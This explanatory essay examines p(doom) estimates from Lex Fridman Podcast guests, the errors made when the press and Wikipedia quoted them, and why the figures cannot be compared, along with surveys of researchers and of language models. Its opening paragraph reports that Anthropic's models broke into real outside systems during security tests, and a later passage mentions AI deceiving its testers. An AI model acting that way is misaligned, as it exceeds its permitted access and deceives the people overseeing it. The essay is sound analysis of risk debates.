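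In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In September 2026, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though he said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

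### Hassabis declines to give a number

Fridman asked Hassabis his "ridiculous question" about p(doom) a month after the Pichai episode, and Hassabis agreed that the notion was a bit ridiculous. He said he had no number because one would "imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he didn't know how other people got theirs. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering in itself.

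He said nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how controllable they will be. Some problems may be much easier than people expect, and others harder. He said AI might cure all diseases and take people to the stars, or it might lead to doom, and concluded that the only rational approach was "cautious optimism". He said researchers should use the scientific method to define the risks more precisely and then address them, and he thought this work probably needed ten times more effort than it was getting.

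Fridman asked Hassabis about bad actors and AI itself, and Hassabis replied that both were equally important to address, but on different timescales. He said bad actors can already repurpose a general technology, and he had heard no clear way to keep powerful systems from them while leaving those systems open to everyone else. Developers must also make sure systems stay within their guardrails as they become more autonomous, he said. He added that AI could give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, but only if that AI was reliable. He thought the problem might require the United States and China to agree on some basic standards.

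Like Pichai, Hassabis hopes that the world will rally as AGI gets closer. He told Fridman he would like the final steps to resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries collaborate, though he admitted that geopolitics made this difficult. He also wants researchers to measure the danger before then, so his plan depends less than Pichai's on people becoming alarmed in time.

His objection to precise numbers is reasonable. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check such forecasts against thousands of past days, but nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence. Still, he could have given a wide range, such as 1% to 30%, which would have reflected the uncertainty and been more informative than "non-negligible".

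He doesn't need even a range for some decisions. Suppose extra safety research would remove one hundredth of the risk. With 8 billion people alive, that would save an average of 800,000 lives if the risk is 1%, and 24 million if it is 30%. Either result would justify a great deal of spending, so his call for ten times more effort doesn't depend on a p(doom). Researchers can also start with narrower, measurable questions, such as how often a system deceives its testers. The Future of Life Institute notes that he has called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous".

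The difference between 1% and 30% matters when the precaution has serious downsides. Suppose stopping work on AGI for a decade would remove the risk from AI, but would do as much harm as a 5% chance of doom because diseases would go uncured and other dangers unaddressed. It would then be better to carry on if the risk from AI were 1% and to stop if it were 30%. Hassabis recommends that developers "proceed", which doesn't follow merely from the risk being "non-negligible". He must also believe that the risk is towards the low end, that stopping is impossible, or that stopping wouldn't help.

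Without a rough figure, it is also hard to tell whether the extra research is working. In August 2026, a year after his interview, his colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, still described the odds of extinction as "not zero", according to Fortune (2026). Both of them could be right whether the risk had fallen from 30% to 1% in that year or risen from 1% to 30%.

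## How far can figures quoted from the podcast be trusted?

Most people see these answers second-hand, in a news story or in Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates, which gives each person one line. The table accurately lists Fridman at 10%, dated 5 June 2025, with a link to the sentence in the transcript where he gave the figure. The figures quoted for his guests are less reliable.

### From the show into print

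Wikipedia gives Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.9% to 99.999999%, and the two ends of that range come from different sources. Yampolskiy gave the higher figure himself, but not on the show. He posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X on 12 March 2024, almost three months before his episode came out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman introduces him with "99.99 and many more nines percent", probably with that post in mind.

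The lower end comes from Altchek, who incorrectly wrote in June 2024 that Yampolskiy had told Fridman the chance was 99.9% within the next hundred years. Fridman suggested the hundred years, and Yampolskiy mentioned 99.9% in the episode when discussing how reliable the mathematical checking of an AI system could get. Altchek seems to have combined a shortened form of the number in the introduction with the time limit in Fridman's question. Wikipedia's note on the entry also says "Within the next 100 years", although the post on X has no time limit.

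Each extra nine cuts the chance of survival by a factor of ten. A p(doom) of 99.9% leaves a one in a thousand chance, and 99.999999% leaves one in a hundred million. In September 2026 Axios printed 99.99%, which leaves one in ten thousand, without saying where the figure came from.

Kevin Okemwa repeated the 99.9% in Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* and added that Yampolskiy recommends developing a perpetual safety machine. Yampolskiy had cited that machine as an example of something impossible. The following year, Okemwa wrote in *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* that "multiple reports" suggest a 99.999999% probability that AI could end humanity. The article didn't mention Yampolskiy, so readers could not tell that the number matched the one in his post.

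In the same article, Okemwa took Pichai's answer from Axios, which had shortened it with an ellipsis, and put "pretty high" in the headline as Pichai's view of the probability of doom. Pichai had used those words for the "underlying" risk, before people respond to it. The headline does mention that he expects humanity to rally, but a reader could easily conclude that Google's chief executive considers doom likely.

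El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reported that Pichai had acknowledged a considerable risk, but made clear that the 10% was Fridman's figure and that Pichai gave none. In its translation, he says humanity would unite if the risk "were" really high, which in Spanish suggests that it isn't. PPC Land focused on his idea that the risk corrects itself, but expanded an answer of about a minute and a half into a mechanism with "four interconnected stages", although Pichai never mentioned any stages.

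Journalists also changed the outcome being estimated. In June 2025 Axios listed Fridman's 10% with figures from Musk and Amodei, and concluded that AI's makers see a one in ten, maybe one in five, chance that it "wipes away our species". But Fridman had asked about civilization, and its collapse does not imply extinction, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so whatever destroyed the world's institutions would need some further way to kill the survivors. If half of such collapses led to extinction (an invented share), Fridman's 10% would mean a 5% chance of extinction.

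The figures have also reached academic writing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Wikipedia among its sources and gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, although its footnote quotes a broader definition. The two papers appeared a month apart, and one gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% while the other gives 50%. Both figures come from Hinton, who in June 2024 gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10% to 20% as his estimate with everything considered.

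Both Wikipedia and *The AI Risk Spectrum* list LeCun's p(doom) as less than 0.01%. The note to the Wikipedia entry quotes a comparison that contains no number, "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". LeCun didn't give Fridman a number either.

### Three different questions

Even with every answer copied correctly, it would be hard to compare the guests, because Fridman changed the question.

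| Guest | Cause | Outcome | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, June 2024 | Superintelligent AI | Destruction of all human civilization | The next hundred years |
| Sundar Pichai, June 2025 | AGI and then ASI | Destruction of all human civilization | None, though Fridman called the threat "long-term" |
| Demis Hassabis, July 2025 | Not stated | Human civilization "destroys itself" | None |

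Fridman's definition of p(doom) omits the cause, the time horizon and the condition. The missing cause did little harm in practice, because in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript he uses the term "P-Doom" just before he gives the definition, and Hassabis answers about AI. The other two omissions are more serious.

None of the three questions says whether to assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that it gets built and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if it is. Another thinks there is only a 20% chance that it gets built, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

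0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

Both would answer "10%" to Fridman's question. If a company then announced that it had built superintelligence, the first person's estimate would rise to 12.5% and the second's to 50%. Wikipedia's table mixes the two kinds of estimate. The 50% it gives for Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assumes that superintelligence exists, but this condition appears only in a footnote.

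The time horizon can make a bigger difference. Hubinger's estimate in the same table is over 10%, close to Fridman's, but it covers only the next decade. If Fridman meant 10% over a century, then at a constant yearly risk his estimate for a decade would be only about 1%, far below Hubinger's.

However, a constant yearly risk is only a convenient assumption. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, and nearly all the danger in the first few years after it arrives, would give almost the same figure for a decade as for a century. To convert one figure into the other, we need to know when the person expects the danger to come.

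One person's answer can also depend on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that building it leads to extinction. Wikipedia's table lists him at 50%.

### Podcast guests and AI researchers

Fridman chooses guests who are prominent or have strong views, and they decide whether to come, so they are not a sample of expert opinion. He doesn't ask all of them about doom, and those who refuse to give a number may think differently from those who give one. None of the seven guests from Verdon to Huang gave a probability of doom on the show, so no average can be calculated for them.

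*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much selection can matter. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI risk than most. But selection may not explain the whole gap, since the organizers changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

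The 2023 figures come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Different groups answered different versions of the question. The 1,321 people asked without a time limit gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 655 people asked about the next 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

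The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Fridman's 10% lies between the two, so whether he seems more or less worried than other researchers depends on which one is used. The hundred-year limit made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps most respondents expect any catastrophe to happen within a century, or perhaps they gave a general level of worry without paying much attention to the wording. If they did the latter, converting their answers from one time horizon to another would make the answers look more precise than they are.

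A researcher who trains AI models isn't necessarily an expert on whether those models could destroy civilization. Field, who surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to give the median less weight. But people often study AI safety because they are already worried about AI, so asking only safety specialists would bias the median upward.

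The researcher survey is three years old and records opinion from before AI became much more capable. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models the survey's question without a time limit. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement with Fridman is not evidence that he is right. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. People who ask a chatbot for its p(doom) may therefore hear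 a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

### Fridman as an interviewer

Some journalists think Fridman is too easy on his guests. Elizabeth Lopatto described him in The Verge in 2023 as a "softball interviewer" with a following among the tech elite. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg said in 2024 that technology chief executives see the show as a friendlier alternative to adversarial interviews. Helen Lewis wrote in The Atlantic that he "does not maintain even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment". She complained, among other things, that he let Donald Trump make false claims unchallenged.

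His colleagues at MIT see the same manner as a strength. Manolis Kellis, a professor there, says, "He's a listener. He's there to learn," and adds that Fridman isn't pushing an agenda or trying to seem smart. A relaxed guest with two hours to talk can explain what a number would leave out. Yampolskiy had time to say that the bad outcomes he has in mind include futures in which everyone survives, and Hassabis had time to explain why he has no number.

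A tougher interview might not have produced better p(doom) figures. Pichai could have named a number under pressure, but he would probably have made it up on the spot. But Fridman failed to ask a friendly follow-up question about whether the risk was still high after allowing for humanity's response, and over what period. The answer would have spared the journalists much guesswork and interested listeners who wanted to learn.

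Gentle questioning is a further problem when the guest runs a company that builds AI, because such a guest has an interest in sounding responsible about the danger and optimistic about the outcome. Pichai and Hassabis both sounded roughly like this, and they may well have meant it. But Fridman did not ask either of them what level of risk would make them stop, which would have been harder to answer and more informative than a p(doom).

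### Is the number worth quoting?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Isaac King argued against the term because it doesn't specify the outcome, the time horizon or what the probability is conditional on. The term probably first appeared on the same forum in 2009. Critics have also suggested that people quote a p(doom) mostly to show that they belong to the group that has thought seriously about AI risk.

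Better questions would solve much of King's problem, but they wouldn't answer Hinton's objection. He told CNN, in a remark that Axios quoted, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Asking for the probability of extinction by 2100 if somebody builds superintelligence would make it clearer what the answer was about, but it would still be a gut feeling.

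The audience has also grown. According to Axios, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. Many of those readers would take a researcher's rough estimate of 10% as a measured risk.

The best defence of rough numbers is that words can hide disagreement. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% can both call the risk "non-negligible" and think they agree. When Yampolskiy says 99.999999% and LeCun compares doom to an asteroid strike, the gap is obvious, even if each is off by a factor of ten. A listener can then ask which assumptions produce it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but treats experts' estimates as useful for setting priorities.

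Precision also matters less if even a small risk would justify spending a lot on safety. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the growth AI might bring against the risk of extinction and asks when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how high a risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety research.

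The same reasoning supports Hassabis' call for ten times more effort, which he made without giving a p(doom). But it assumes that the research removes a reasonable share of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme costs $50 billion and removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, and that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million. The programme is then worth $8 billion if the chance that everyone dies is 1%, and $80 billion if it is 10%, so whether to fund it depends on which of those two guesses is used. Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, would expect research on control to remove almost none of the risk in the long run, so he could vote against the programme even if he accepted the highest p(doom) of anyone.
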